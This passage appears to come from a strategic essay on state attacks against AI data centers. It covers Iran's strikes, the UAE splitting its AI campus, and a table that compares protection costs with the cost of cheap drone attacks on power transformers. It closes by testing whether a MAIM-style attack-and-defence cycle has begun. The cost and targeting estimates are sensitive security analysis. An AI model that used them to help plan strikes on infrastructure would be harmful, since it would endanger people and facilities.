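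Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* treats the redesign as a victory. The Iranian newspaper says splitting up the campus will multiply the costs of energy, security and cooling. The article exaggerates, since the first phase is going ahead. But it suggests some Iranians see a benefit in making their neighbors pay for protection, and the April video cost Iran almost nothing.

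### What each side would pay

The table shows what protection would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt, $30 billion data center, and how an attacker within drone range could counter it. All the figures are rough estimates except the price of the Patriot air-defense battery.

| Protection | Cost to the defender | Attacker's cheapest answer | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying the halls | $450 million to $2.25 billion, and perhaps a year's delay | Hit the transformers that supply the site | $2 million |
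| One Patriot battery with missiles | $1.1 billion | Send more drones than it has missiles | $5 million |
| Splitting the site into ten | $1.2–1.8 billion | Hit the transformers at all ten sites | $4 million |
| Spare power and cooling equipment for a quarter of the site | $900 million | Attack again after each repair | $2 million each time |
| A tenth more computing at another site | $3 billion | Hit that site too | $400,000 |

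The attacker's costs assume $50,000 per drone and four drones per large transformer. A single site has ten such transformers, and each smaller site has two. To counter the Patriots, the attacker needs 100 drones. Splitting the site adds 20 to 30 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, though that range is a guess. Power and cooling equipment makes up 60 percent of this non-chip cost.

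On these figures the attacker pays less than 1 percent of what the defender does, because it attacks what is outside the buried data center. By contrast, no conventional bomb at any price could overcome another 50 meters of rock over Iran's halls.

A defender that combines several kinds of protection is in a better position than the table suggests. Patriot missiles cost millions of dollars each, far more than the $50,000 drones they would shoot down, but guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are much cheaper. They might force an attacker to send hundreds of drones instead of 40. Spare transformers might then shorten a stoppage from years to weeks. Splitting the site across several locations also protects most of the computing if the attacker runs out of drones or cannot find them all, though it makes training harder.

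China or the United States would also have to reach much farther to strike the other's territory than Iran would to strike the Gulf states. Twenty cruise missiles, two for each transformer, would cost $40 million at $2 million each, not counting the submarines or aircraft to launch them. That is still less than a tenth of the lowest price for caverns.

For nuclear powers, the risk of war is by far the attacker's largest expected cost. In the example above, an attack had to bring a benefit of more than $625 billion to justify that risk, so no plausible saving on weapons would change the decision. The defender mostly loses time, because a company or country that delays a year to dig might lose its lead. Governments that rely on retaliation to protect their data centers may therefore spend little on burying them, while those without nuclear weapons, such as the Emirates, have to buy physical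 protection or rely on an ally.

### Has a cycle begun?

The Emirates' redesign is the best candidate so far for a reaction, and it does fairly well on the three tests used for earlier bombs and bunkers. The review started after Iran's attacks began. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the war was the reason, but G42, the company in charge, mentioned only continuous review. Without the war, the government might still have spread out its data centers to find enough electricity, but it would have had little reason to add missile interceptors.

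The threat was general, though, and not specific to AI. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may also go below ground. The plan is also unfinished, which makes it weaker evidence than a completed tunnel.

Iran's attack on Amazon was also a reaction, but to American and Israeli bombing, not to any steps Amazon had taken to protect its data centers. Iran said it had targeted the company's infrastructure. It used weapons it already had, in a war that was not about AI, so the attack is poor evidence that states will behave as MAIM predicts. No government has publicly acknowledged attacking a rival's data center to slow its AI research.

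Other developments fit the cycle less well. AI companies are planning air-gapped networks mainly because they fear theft and sabotage, and no known sabotage of an AI project prompted the work. China put a small AI center in tunnels at a hydroelectric plant, but the stated reasons were power and temperature. The United States began looking for a successor to the MOP a year before Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed MAIM, and the successor is meant for buried military and nuclear sites.

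Attackers and defenders are therefore influencing each other over data centers, but this would become a cycle only if an attacker developed or bought a new weapon because a data center had become harder to hit. If the Emirates build their interceptors, the first such weapon is more likely to be a larger or faster drone than a heavier penetrator.
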